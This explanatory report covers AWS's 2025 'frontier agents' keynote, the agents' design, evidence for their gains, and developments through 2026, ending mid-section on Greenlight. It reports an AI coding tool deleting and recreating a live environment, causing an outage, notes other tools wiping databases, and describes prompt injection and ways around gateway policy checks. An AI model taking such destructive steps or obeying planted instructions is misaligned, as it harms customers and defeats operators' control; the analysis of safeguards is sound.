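# Matt Garman's re:Invent 2025 keynote on autonomous "frontier agents"

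## Garman's case for agents that work for days

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations over the internet. It presents new products to the developers and companies that use its services at re:Invent, its yearly conference in Las Vegas. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, gave the opening keynote on 2 December 2025, with more than 60,000 people at the conference and almost two million watching online. He announced dozens of products, from chips to databases, but the speech's central argument was about "frontier agents", AWS's name for AI systems that pursue a goal for hours or days without a person directing them.

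A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. Coding assistants work in much the same way inside a programmer's editor. Early ones completed a line and later ones wrote whole files on request, but the programmer still decided every step. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. If a test fails, an agent can read the code, change it, run the test again, read the new error and try something else. Many coding assistants also started each session with no memory of earlier ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer workflow poised for change as AWS advances continuous-learning AI agents* (2025). AWS's own coding tool, Kiro, which turns a request into a written specification and then into code, had the same problem. Garman acknowledged on stage that a developer who went home for the day had to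 explain everything to Kiro again the next morning.

### From missing returns to billions of agents

Garman began by conceding that customers "haven't yet seen the returns that match up to the promise of AI", according to Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript on the programmers' site DEV Community. He said companies had so far bought assistants, and that material returns were starting to appear only now that agents could carry out tasks on a customer's behalf. He called the arrival of agents an "inflection point" and expected it to affect business as much as the internet or the cloud had. In some cases, he said, agents already let people do ten times as much. He also told SiliconANGLE, without explaining how he reached the figure, that agents would supply the next 80% to 90% of the value that companies get from AI (*AWS CEO Matt Garman declares a new era*, 2025).

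Sources differ on how many agents Garman foresaw. Kazuya's transcript has "billions of agents inside of every company", while GeekWire (2025) quoted him as saying "millions". Transcription software can easily confuse the two words, but "billions" is likelier because it appears again a few sentences later in the transcript, in a remark about the future of organisations in general. It also makes more sense as a total for the whole economy than as a number for each company.

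None of this explains why agents should succeed where assistants had disappointed. For that Garman turned to a project inside Amazon.

### Six people and 76 days

Anthony, a distinguished engineer (a very senior rank) at Amazon, was working on rebuilding a large system from its basic design up. He and his colleagues first thought the work would take about 30 developers 18 months. Six people finished it in 76 days with the existing Kiro tool. AWS later identified the system as the inference engine of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Garman contrasted the result with the 10% to 20% gains of earlier coding tools and spoke of "orders of magnitude more efficiency".

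The plan called for 30 developers for 18 months, or 540 developer-months. Six people instead worked for 76 days, about two and a half months, which is roughly 15 developer-months and a 36-fold reduction in labor. The calendar time fell about sevenfold.

The 540 months in that ratio are an estimate of work that was never done, and later AWS accounts give different figures. In Amazon's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, a blog post of June 2026, Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI, gives the estimate as 12 to 18 months, which puts the ratio between 24 and 36. Alison Kay, who runs AWS in the UK and Ireland, said she would once have guessed 40 engineers and 12 months, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*, which makes the ratio 32. The estimate may also cover more work than the 76 days did. Clare Liguori, a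 senior AWS engineer who works mostly on Kiro, said in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (2026) that the original estimate included moving customers and models to the new system, whereas the 76 days were spent building it. If the move took additional time, the ratio compares a larger job with a smaller one.

There was also no comparison team. Liguori said the six included two distinguished engineers and some of Amazon's strongest specialists in the field, and they were writing new software, with no old code to work around. A group like that would probably have beaten a plan for 30 developers with any tools, though nobody knows by how much. Garman also picked the project because it had gone so well. Two days after the keynote, Deepak Singh, the vice president in charge of AWS's developer tools, told another audience that some developers gained 10% to 20% while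 others gained five or ten times with the same tools, according to Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcript of his session.

Sivasubramanian's post gives one measurement of the six at work, an increase from 2 commits (saved sets of code changes) per developer per week to 40. That is a factor of 20, well short of 36. There is also good reason to distrust commits as a measure, because Sivasubramanian writes that they are surging while the features that reach customers have not kept pace.

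Better evidence came from Amazon's retail business, which followed about 50 ordinary teams for most of a year as they worked through their normal backlogs in existing code. It compared the number of features each team delivered per work cycle with that team's own past rate. AWS reports a median gain of 4.5 times. By Liguori's account, that is the median for only the better half of the teams, which had reorganised their work around agents as well as adopting the tools. The other half gained less than three times, so the median for the whole group lies somewhere near three. The teams also chose for themselves whether to reorganise, and those already doing well may have been the ones with time to do so. AWS's product page *Agentic AI that moves as fast as you do* still puts the 76-day project and the 4.5 figure in a single sentence, although the first is a comparison with a plan and the second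 is based on a count of features delivered.

A threefold gain for a typical team would still be remarkable, but it is a twelfth of what the keynote story implies, and some of it may owe little to AI. In a ten-day experiment at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, six engineers made 556 commits, compared with their usual 96. They credited three factors of about 1.5 each: faster routine work, quick access to expertise that agents had captured, and uninterrupted concentration. The engineers had no on-call duty and few meetings, which a manager could arrange without agents, and a senior colleague had spent three weeks beforehand dividing the work into well-defined pieces.

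### What the team learned, and what AWS built from it

Garman said customers always asked him how the six had done it. He answered that the six made modest gains for the first few weeks, until they changed how they worked. He drew three lessons from their experience, and AWS made each a defining trait of the new agents.

At first the engineers gave Kiro small tasks and checked every result. Work sped up sharply once they knew what the tool did well and could give it broad goals instead. AWS concluded from this that agents should be autonomous, with a person setting the goal and the agent working out how to reach it.

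They had also been thinking about tasks one at a time, when their speed depended on how many were running at once. So a frontier agent has to be scalable, meaning that one agent can handle several tasks at a time and a customer can spread work over many copies of it.

As the team ran more tasks in parallel, people became the bottleneck because agents kept coming back with questions. The team's commit history showed that progress stopped whenever everyone was asleep. Garman therefore called for agents that could work for "hours, maybe even days" on goals he described as ambitious and "sometimes frankly amorphous".

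AWS was not quite consistent about how independently the agents would work. Amazon's written announcement says "without constant intervention" in its summary and "without requiring intervention" in its main text, which is a much stronger promise. SiliconANGLE's report extends the period to "hours or weeks". The first three frontier agents were the Kiro autonomous agent for software development, the AWS Security Agent and the AWS DevOps Agent, which handles faults in running systems. All three leave final decisions about changes to people.

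The reasoning from project to product has a gap. The six engineers used an older tool, and frontier agents are a response to what they wished that tool could do. If the agents had also worked through the night, their working time could have tripled at most, from eight hours a day to 24, and the engineers would have had up to three times as much code to review in the morning. Review was already the kind of work that held them up. In 2026, Liguori described this pressure in teams that run several agents. He said that people stay up late perfecting instructions for an overnight run, and that less experienced engineers can find it harder to judge generated code than to write code themselves.

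The lessons were as much about people as about software. The team had to learn how to state a goal and when to leave an agent alone, skills that customers don't acquire by switching on a product. Sivasubramanian's post makes the same point about Amazon, where teams that expected immediate gains without changing their workflows "were disappointed".

### Running time and task length

"Working for days" can mean that an agent runs for days or that it completes work that would take a skilled person days. AWS's definition covers only running time, but the value Garman described depends on the size of the task.

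METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the size of software tasks by how long they take people. It pays experienced professionals to do the tasks, times them, and gives AI agents the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure does not measure how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a five-hour task within an hour or two. Another agent might run all weekend on easy work, retrying failed attempts or going down a long list. METR would not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Garman's demonstration was similar to that example,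 since the Kiro autonomous agent upgraded one software library in 15 separate services. This would save a developer a tedious week, but it consists largely of one modest job done 15 times.

The strongest model METR had measured by the end of December 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Kiro offered to its users. Aigazine reported that its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from just under 2 hours to more than 20. This means that on tidy, self-contained tasks, the model had an even chance of completing what takes a person a little over half a working day. The people used for comparison were new to the task, and METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelancers rather than people who know the project. A two-day assignment would have failed more often than not. An agent could run for two days in December 2025, but METR's figures gave customers little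 reason to expect two days' worth of sound work from one large task.

Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, or a day and a half of work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the number literally, since the range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was marking all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. METR (2026) explained in a note on its methods that none of the tasks took a person longer than 30 hours, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the rate of doubling changed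 by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. The recent gains also don't look like an effect of easy tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the models of late 2025 had already made the harder step.

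In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit, but still judged it unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and growth on some capabilities remains exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

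So by late 2026 "days" had become a fair description of the software tasks that leading models could complete, provided a program could check the answer. That description did not extend to the "amorphous" goals in Garman's definition or to ordinary office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared a METR-style projection for September 2026, 26.7 hours at 80% success, with what OpenAI and Google had reported about AI use inside their own companies. The projection was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Critics have questioned the index Naam used to make the projection, but the company figures do not depend on it, and even ten times the larger one would be only two hours.

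## The three agents and the decisions left to people

Garman explained each frontier agent with a hypothetical example from a software company's working week. In all three examples, the agent works in the background and a person decides what to do with the result.

### Fifteen pull requests

Large applications often consist of many small programs, called services. Each can have its own repository, which stores a project's code and its history. In Garman's first example, according to Kazuya's transcript, a company has to upgrade a library (ready-made code that programs share) in 15 services. With the existing Kiro tool, a developer would open the first repository, ask for the change, correct what the tool had missed, run the tests and create a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project. The developer would then repeat this 14 times. With the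 Kiro autonomous agent, the developer describes the upgrade once. The agent asks clarifying questions, finds the affected repositories, changes the code, runs the full set of tests and opens 15 pull requests.

Kyle Seaman, Kiro's product lead, described the steps in between in *Introducing Kiro autonomous agent*. The agent copies the repositories into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and writes down what the finished work must do. It then coordinates several sub-agents. One researches and plans, another writes code, and a third checks the output before the work moves on. A user can run ten tasks at once and can restrict each sandbox's access to the internet.

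Kiro's autonomous agent does not wait for a person to approve its plan. An AWS community member tried the preview on a small to-do-list application and asked for a way to mark tasks as high, medium or low priority. The agent went straight from the request to a pull request, according to Nao San, in *[AWS] Catching up on the basic functions of Kiro Autonomous Agent (Preview)*. The older Kiro had waited for the developer to approve a specification first. Nao San concluded that the first request now had to be more exact, since a misunderstanding that a developer might have spotted in the plan ends up in the finished code.

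The agent can also stop partway through a task. Kiro's documentation page *Creating tasks* lists a "Needs attention" status for tasks that can't continue until a person answers a question. If that happens at midnight, the task waits until morning, the same delay that frustrated the six engineers on the 76-day project.

Garman called the 15 pull requests "merge-ready", while Seaman wrote that they were "for review". The agent saves a developer the prompting and repeated explanations, but the developer still has 15 changes to read and most of the reviewing to do. Passing tests show only that the upgrade hasn't broken anything the tests cover.

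How well the review works also depends on the customer. The agent works on a separate branch, or parallel copy, of the code, and Kiro's *GitHub* page explains that it can't write directly to a protected branch. GitHub, which hosts the repositories, leaves that protection to their owners. The agent has permission to write code and change the files that control automated checks, so without branch protection the customer would be relying on it to open a pull request as designed. The customer also has to choose repositories carefully, because Kiro's *Using the agent* warns that the agent will follow instructions it finds in their code "even if these are malicious".

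### From a design document to a test attack

In Garman's second example, a company has an approved way of handling credit-card details, and a developer mistakenly uses another. If the company found out late, it might have to throw away months of work. The AWS Security Agent checks the design document against the company's rules before anyone writes code. It later checks the pull request against the same rules and suggests corrections. Once the code is complete, the agent can run a penetration test (an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses) and report the weaknesses it has confirmed, along with code to fix them.

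The agent does the reading and attacking by itself, within limits that people set. According to AWS's launch post, a security team can use AWS's ready-made rules or write its own. For example, a company might require developers to keep audit logs for only 90 days. The agent would flag code that keeps them for 365 days. An ordinary scanner would probably pass that code because it works and is secure. If a design document is too vague to judge, the agent returns "insufficient data", and the security team has to ask the developers for more detail.

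Penetration tests need more preparation. The customer chooses the target addresses, provides any login details and proves that it owns each internet domain, which makes it harder to use the agent against somebody else's website. A person then starts the test. Afterwards, the security team can read a log of the agent's actions, the application's responses and the agent's reasons for each test. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS puts Kiro and other AI agents to work* (2025), the agent applies a fix only after developers accept it.

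### From an alarm to a proposed fix

In the third case, an alarm goes off in production, the live systems that customers use, because a program is having trouble logging in to its database. The AWS DevOps Agent starts investigating before the engineer on call has reached a computer. It combines a map of how the company's systems depend on one another with logs, performance data and the record of recent releases. Working back from the alarm, it finds that a mistake in a release changed the program's access permissions. It proposes a correction and an automatic check to catch similar mistakes before release. In Garman's telling, the engineer then reviews the change and approves the fix.

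At launch, the agent did not carry out the repair after that approval. GeekWire reported that it stopped at a "mitigation plan", which AWS's post on the product described as a specification for developers, or a coding tool such as Kiro, to carry out. Engineers could question the agent during an investigation or direct it to particular logs. Later versions could make changes themselves, but an operator had to approve each one, according to Classmethod's August 2026 test, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

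In AWS's post, the author, Sébastien Stormacq, also tested the agent live on a program designed to fail. The agent correctly worked out that someone had been triggering the errors on purpose. That is a good sign, but the program was tiny and had one obvious fault, and the agent had too little information to recommend longer-term improvements.

### What the agents remember

Garman said the Kiro autonomous agent "doesn't forget". If a developer objects to how the first of the 15 pull requests handles errors, the agent corrects the other 14 and applies the lesson to later work.

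Garman's "collective memory", built from a whole team's discussions and decisions, belonged to a team version with a waiting list. The preview's memory was narrower. According to Kiro's documentation, the agent learns from comments only if they come from the person who created the task, so it learns nothing lasting from a senior colleague who reviews the same code. It applies what it learns to every repository, even those where the team prefers to do things differently. Chats and task logs expire after 90 days.

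Deepak Singh, who runs AWS's developer tools, told VentureBeat that engineers can see what the agents have learned and remove any of it, such as something false an agent picked up from team messages. In the 2026 version, users can view and delete these lessons on a settings page but can't edit them or add their own, according to Kiro's *Memory*. They can write their own rules in separate "steering" files.

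Deleting a lesson affects only future work. Code the agent wrote under a false lesson stays in place until somebody finds it, and engineers have no reason to look at the settings page until they notice the mistake.

### "Tons of human guardrails"

Garman defined frontier agents as working "without requiring human intervention or direction". In his VentureBeat interview, Singh said the agents "are never going to check the code into production" and that engineers remained responsible for whatever they released, including code an agent had written. "Right now, you still require tons of human guardrails at every step", he said, but he expected agents to need fewer as methods for checking AI-written code improved.

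Singh's first remark is compatible with Garman's definition if "without intervention" covers only the time between giving an agent a job and getting the result. His second remark is harder to reconcile with the definition, because "every step" includes that time. The documentation supports Singh. The Kiro autonomous agent stops to ask questions, and people set the limits of a penetration test before it begins.

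Leaving the last decision to a person is a safeguard only if that person has the time and knowledge to refuse. A film shown during the keynote featured an engineer who approved a fix at night and "went back to sleep in a few minutes". AWS presented this as a benefit, which it is for a simple fault, but a half-awake engineer may also accept a plausible diagnosis that is wrong. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a later AWS piece by two of the company's scientists, warns of "approval fatigue" when companies use human sign-off as their main control and recommends automatic limits that an agent can't get around. Garman had announced a product in the keynote that sets such limits for agents that customers build themselves.

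### Ground rules for customers' own agents

Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's set of services for building, running and monitoring agents. Garman compared controlling agents to raising teenagers, who need some freedom once they start driving but also ground rules, such as a curfew and going no more than five miles an hour over the speed limit. He said that rules written into an agent's own code "can only provide you weak guarantees" and are hard to audit, because agents write and run new code as they work. As a result, he said, most customers felt unable to use agents for their most valuable work.

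Another reason, according to the two AWS scientists, is that the language model inside an agent doesn't reliably distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can make the model break its rules by hiding an instruction in a customer's message or a web page. But the model can affect the outside world only by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. AgentCore Policy therefore checks each call at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

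In Garman's example, an administrator types an instruction to block refunds above $1,000. A language model translates it into Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, and other software checks the result mathematically for errors, such as conditions that no request could meet. When the agent tries to issue a refund, the gateway compares the amount with the limit and blocks anything higher, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The gateway also blocks any action that no rule permits, so the company needs a second rule to allow smaller refunds.

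A fixed rule of this kind reliably catches an action when the problem is visible in the request, such as an excessive amount, a forbidden tool or a caller without the right role. AWS's *Schema constraints* limits ordinary rules to the caller's identity and the details of the current tool call, so an agent could still pay out $1,200 as two refunds of $600, or send $900 to a customer who was owed nothing. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) includes later examples from AWS in which each call looks acceptable by itself. One agent invents an account number and transfers money to it, and another makes dozens of trades in a loop until it exceeds a risk limit. In August 2026, AWS added rules that take account of earlier actions.

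The agent also supplies some of the details in a request. This is harmless in the refund example, provided the tool pays out the same amount that the gateway checked. But another of AWS's sample rules blocks refunds more than 90 days after an order, and it takes the order date from the agent's request. If the agent supplies the wrong date, a refund past the deadline can go through unless the refund program looks up the order itself.

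Customers can also leave gaps when they set the system up. The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with a direct connection to a payment system would bypass the rules. Administrators can also record violations without blocking them, which is useful for testing a new rule. In Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a $2,000 refund that the test's rule prohibited went through in this mode.

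AgentCore Evaluations measures qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an answer is correct or helpful. It samples an agent's real interactions and scores them on 13 ready-made criteria. Customers can add their own criteria by choosing an AI model as the judge and writing its instructions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*. In an example from Amazon's announcement, a company sets an alert for when satisfaction scores fall by 10% over eight hours.

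Garman compared this to checking his doorbell camera and a location app to make sure his teenagers had followed the rules. The service's main weakness is that, like the camera, it records problems but doesn't prevent them. Sampling should reveal a gradual decline in quality or a drop after a company switches to a new model, but it could easily miss a single disastrous refund. An AI judge can also make mistakes.

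### The evidence at launch

Amazon published one statistic and two detailed customer stories about the new agents. It said the DevOps Agent had handled thousands of escalations inside Amazon and found the root cause in an "estimated" 86% or more. Amazon did not explain how it made this estimate or who decided whether a cause was correct, and it gave no success rate for engineers facing the same faults. It also didn't say what happened in the remaining cases. An agent that finds nothing wastes a few minutes, while one that presents the wrong component as the cause can mislead engineers for hours. Customers' results could also differ, since their systems and records may be less familiar to the agent than Amazon's. InfoQ (2026) later reported 94% for the preview, but the two percentages come from different settings and don't show that the agent improved.

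Commonwealth Bank of Australia provided the clearest test. While building a prototype of their next internal cloud platform, its engineers recreated a complex network and identity-management fault, and the agent found the cause in under 15 minutes. The engineers could check the answer because they had set up the fault, but they chose the fault themselves and this was only one case. Amazon said such problems "can take" an experienced engineer hours, but did not give a time for an engineer working on this one.

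The other story came from SmugMug, a photo-hosting company. The Security Agent found an error in an application's logic that exposed information improperly. Andres Ruiz, a SmugMug engineer, said that no existing tool would have caught it, though he thought a human tester probably would have. The discovery was useful because simple scanners tend to miss this kind of flaw, but one success isn't enough to tell how many flaws the agent missed or how many false alarms it raised. SmugMug also said that the tests took hours instead of days and cost a fraction of manual testing, but it gave no prices and didn't compare the agent with a human tester on the same application.

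Amazon gave no customer result for the Kiro autonomous agent, although Garman had based his case for frontier agents on software development. The team on the 76-day project used the older Kiro, so its result doesn't show what the autonomous agent can do.

The launch material also lacks a documented run lasting days. Garman said in an interview that day that agents on Kiro had worked by themselves for "multiple hours" on complex tasks, according to TBPN Digest's *AWS CEO Matt Garman on frontier agents* (2025). Seaman's post shows a much shorter job, in which the Kiro autonomous agent moves some software components from one repository to another. Its first message is from 3:30 p.m., and the two finished pull requests arrive at 3:53. Finishing quickly is not a fault, but AWS had made long running times part of its definition of a frontier agent. The weeks of work that Garman mentioned to SiliconANGLE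 might mean that an agent stays on call for that long, or that it spends all that time on a single problem.

### What customers could use on the day

Amazon announced that all three agents were "available today in preview", a trial stage before general release. GeekWire reported that the Security and DevOps agents were available in preview, but that the Kiro agent would follow in the coming months.

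Both accounts were partly right. Customers could try the Security and DevOps agents that day for free through AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS limited the DevOps Agent's monthly working hours, but the agent could monitor applications in any region. Kiro (2025) said in documentation published on 2 December that the Kiro autonomous agent was "gradually rolling out" to individuals on paid plans, so some subscribers could start at once while others had to wait. Teams could only join the waiting list. In *Introducing Kiro Web*, Seaman (2026) described the re:Invent announcement as "our vision for autonomous software development", which fits the team version better than "available today" did.

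Policy and Evaluations also started as previews. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

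## How the agents were received and how they fared, December 2025 to December 2026

Analysts at Constellation Research, a technology research firm, liked AWS's direction more than its new term for it. In *AWS re:Invent 2025: This one was different*, the firm called the frontier agent a concept "far from fully baked" and guessed that AWS would rename it. Chirag Mehta, an analyst there, called frontier agents "the most murky of terms", though he took the general idea to be that AWS meant to build the best DevOps agent anyone could have. AWS had defined the agents by how they run, so buyers could learn little from the definition about what the agents can do.

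Constellation thought that AWS was really describing teammates and that trust and change management would decide whether the idea worked. It also argued that people shouldn't have to learn how to work with an AI agent, but the six engineers on the 76-day project Garman cited made only modest gains until they had learned how.

Forrester, another research firm, called the new agents and the controls around them "essential building blocks". It wanted easier ways to give agents background on a company's systems, and closer links to business processes. It warned that success would take "additional policy design and significant data and process reengineering", most of which falls to the customer. Forrester also welcomed the fact that Kiro writes a specification before any code. That is more reassuring in the older tool than in the Kiro autonomous agent, which doesn't wait for anyone to approve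 its plan.

S&P Global's *Security at re:Invent 2025* (2026) was more favourable and credited AWS with playing to its strengths as a platform for builders. TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* found the prospect of autonomous agents exciting, provided that customers set clear limits on what the agents may do.

The Register, a technology news site, was the most sceptical. Its article, which survives in ThreatCluster's copy, *AWS admits AI coding tools cause problems*, described cases in which other AI coding tools had wiped drives and databases. The Register asked AWS how it would prevent this. For Kiro, a spokesperson pointed to pull requests, logs of the agent's work, and a sandbox whose permissions the user sets. AWS did not answer the same question about the DevOps Agent. The Register concluded that customers still had to make a "leap of faith". It also cited a study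 in which AI agents failed at least 70% of simple office tasks, but that is weak evidence about coding agents and supports its scepticism less than the missing answer does.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, an accident at AWS interrupted Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to see and manage their AWS spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

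Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said someone had incorrectly set up a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), a mistake that could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

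Amazon's account and the Financial Times's overlap more than Amazon's tone suggests. They disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Amazon did not deny that an AI tool had deleted the environment, and it called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration of its own.

It is unclear from either account whether the tool was the newly announced Kiro autonomous agent. Amazon's engineers could have had either version, since the older Kiro went on general sale on 17 November, according to Caylent, an AWS partner, and the autonomous agent began reaching customers on 2 December. The behaviour fits the older tool better. The autonomous agent works in a sandbox, whereas a coding tool on an engineer's own computer can run commands with the engineer's access, so a role with too much access more naturally explains an accident with the older tool. It would therefore be wrong to count the incident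 as a failure of frontier agents, but it is relevant to Garman's case for them, which he had built on the older Kiro.

Amazon is right that permissions were part of the cause, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion. But the permissions only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times is right, the tool decided that deleting a live environment was a reasonable way to finish its task. A person with the same access could have made the same mistake. However, an engineer who knows that customers depend on a system has reason to hesitate and ask a colleague first, and an autonomous tool won't do that unless someone builds in a similar check.

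Amazon's remedy restored peer review for production access. Correcting the role would have been enough if the role had been the whole problem, so the added review means that Amazon dealt with the decision to act as well as the permission to do so. This doesn't amount to an admission about AI, because peer review is also an old precaution against human error.

The incident also shows that pull requests, the safeguard AWS stressed at launch, do not protect against commands that act directly on a running system.

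### Two agents go on general sale

In spring 2026, AWS moved the DevOps Agent and the Security Agent's penetration testing from preview to general availability. It still called them "frontier agents" and still promised that they run "for hours or days without constant human oversight".

AWS reported that penetration tests in the preview took hours instead of weeks, and that the DevOps Agent made work on incidents three to five times faster. Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, cut the time to resolve a fault from two hours to 28 minutes, which is a little over four times faster and near the middle of AWS's range.

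These results are better evidence than the launch material because they come from customers working on their own systems. But as with the launch material, AWS chose which customers to present, and customers who gained nothing had little reason to volunteer. Faults also vary enormously, so a before-and-after figure means most when it covers many similar incidents. Much of the saving on penetration tests may come from not having to wait for a human tester. That helps a company that wants to test every release, but it doesn't show that the agent tests as thoroughly as a person would.

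The gains also come from finishing work quickly, such as completing a penetration test in hours or resolving a fault in 28 minutes, and have little to do with working for days. The DevOps Agent may watch for alarms all year, but each investigation is short.

### Permission by category

At its New York summit in mid-2026, AWS introduced Continuum, a security agent that finds weaknesses in code. It sorts the findings, tests whether an attacker could exploit each one, and proposes a fix with an estimate of what else the change might break. According to GeekWire, Continuum starts in a supervised "learn mode" and may act alone only on the categories of problem the customer has approved. For those, it can apply a fix itself through the customer's existing release process.

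The December 2025 agents left the final decision on each change to a person. With Continuum, a person can decide once for a whole class of changes. Neha Rungta, the AWS director of applied science who led the work, argued that attackers had made this speed necessary, because AI can now combine two medium-severity flaws and a minor one into a critical attack. Her argument is strongest for routine repairs that are easy to reverse, and weaker where a hurried fix could break something customers rely on. The customer has to know which classes of change carry that risk before granting permission.

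AWS was more cautious with its coding agents. The agents did more of the work of checking, testing and cleaning up code, but people still decided whether to merge or deploy it. Deepak Singh said that the faster AI writes code, the more people have to review, test and maintain. He called these "good problems to have, but they are real problems". In December he had predicted that agents would come to need fewer guardrails. Six months later, code review had become a separate product category.

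### The coding agent under other names

The spring announcement did not include the Kiro autonomous agent, although Garman's argument had centred on software development. AWS pursued the idea mostly in other products.

The clearest successor is Kiro Crew, which AWS released as open-source software in August 2026. It runs several Kiro agents at once, across sessions and tools. A developer can leave them to investigate incidents, sort tickets, move code to newer systems or watch pull requests "without active supervision", according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). This is close to the original pitch, as the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026) shows.

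A version for teams followed at re:Invent 2026. Wheatley's *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (2026) reported that agents in the shared workspace learn from one another's mistakes and successes. Garman had promised teams a "collective memory" a year earlier. LeMagIT's *Harnais IA* (2026) reported that analysts and companies expected the team version to require organisational change, much as Forrester had said of the first agents.

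At the same event, AWS offered some help with the review problem. Project Code Confidence, or C2, uses a language model to work out from a program's code and documentation what the program is supposed to do. It then uses software such as Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, to establish whether the code does this under every condition. If the code appears to fail, C2 writes a test to confirm that the bug is real and suggests a fix to developers.

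According to *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, C2 found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in one month in 22 widely used open-source databases and storage systems. One of the bugs, in software that payment systems use, could have charged customers twice. Ordinary tests and tired reviewers miss such bugs because they appear only when events happen in a rare order. Because C2 reproduces each bug, it should waste little of developers' time on false alarms. But C2 has to infer a program's purpose before it can prove anything, and if it infers the wrong purpose, the proof is of little use. AWS has so far opened C2 only to developers who apply for early access.

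### "Agents are customers"

In his keynote on 1 December 2026, Garman gave agents a new role as customers. He told Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, "We at AWS love to be customer obsessed, and agents are customers". He also called them "the super users of the cloud today".

He meant that agents use computing services differently from people. A human analyst sends a query, reads the result and then decides what to ask next. An agent can split the same question into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them together, identify what is missing and send more. It therefore needs computing power within milliseconds and puts a much heavier load on databases. Hinchcliffe (2026) cautioned in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that automated internet traffic includes web crawlers and other simple bots, so it is a poor measure of how much agents do. He accepted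 the more modest point that software acting for people can generate far more requests than its users would. He also thought AWS had a commercial motive, which was to govern agents' work, including work by other companies' models, as well as rent out the computers.

The keynote was more sober than the 2025 one about what held customers back. Garman said that building agents was different from trusting them (Inside IT, *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, 2026). Many companies still had people approve an agent's actions one at a time. If customers can't trust agents to behave as expected, he said, "you are only going to use them for small tasks" (Albertson, *Agents at the center*, 2026).

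*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports the calculation Garman used to support this. He said an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1,000, or just under 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, the agent's error rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500 steps.

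The same arithmetic casts doubt on the promise that agents can work for days. A longer run means more steps, and at 5,000 steps the chance of success falls below 1%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. The second assumption often doesn't hold for coding agents, because they can try again when a test fails. An agent that moves money can't undo a payment to the wrong account by trying again. Garman's figure is therefore too pessimistic for much software work, but it explains why a bank might accept an agent's code and still refuse to let it make transfers.

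### Greenlight and separate identities

AWS responded with Greenlight, a service it released in preview on the day of the keynote. Greenlight relies on automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that uses logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a company would use the service.

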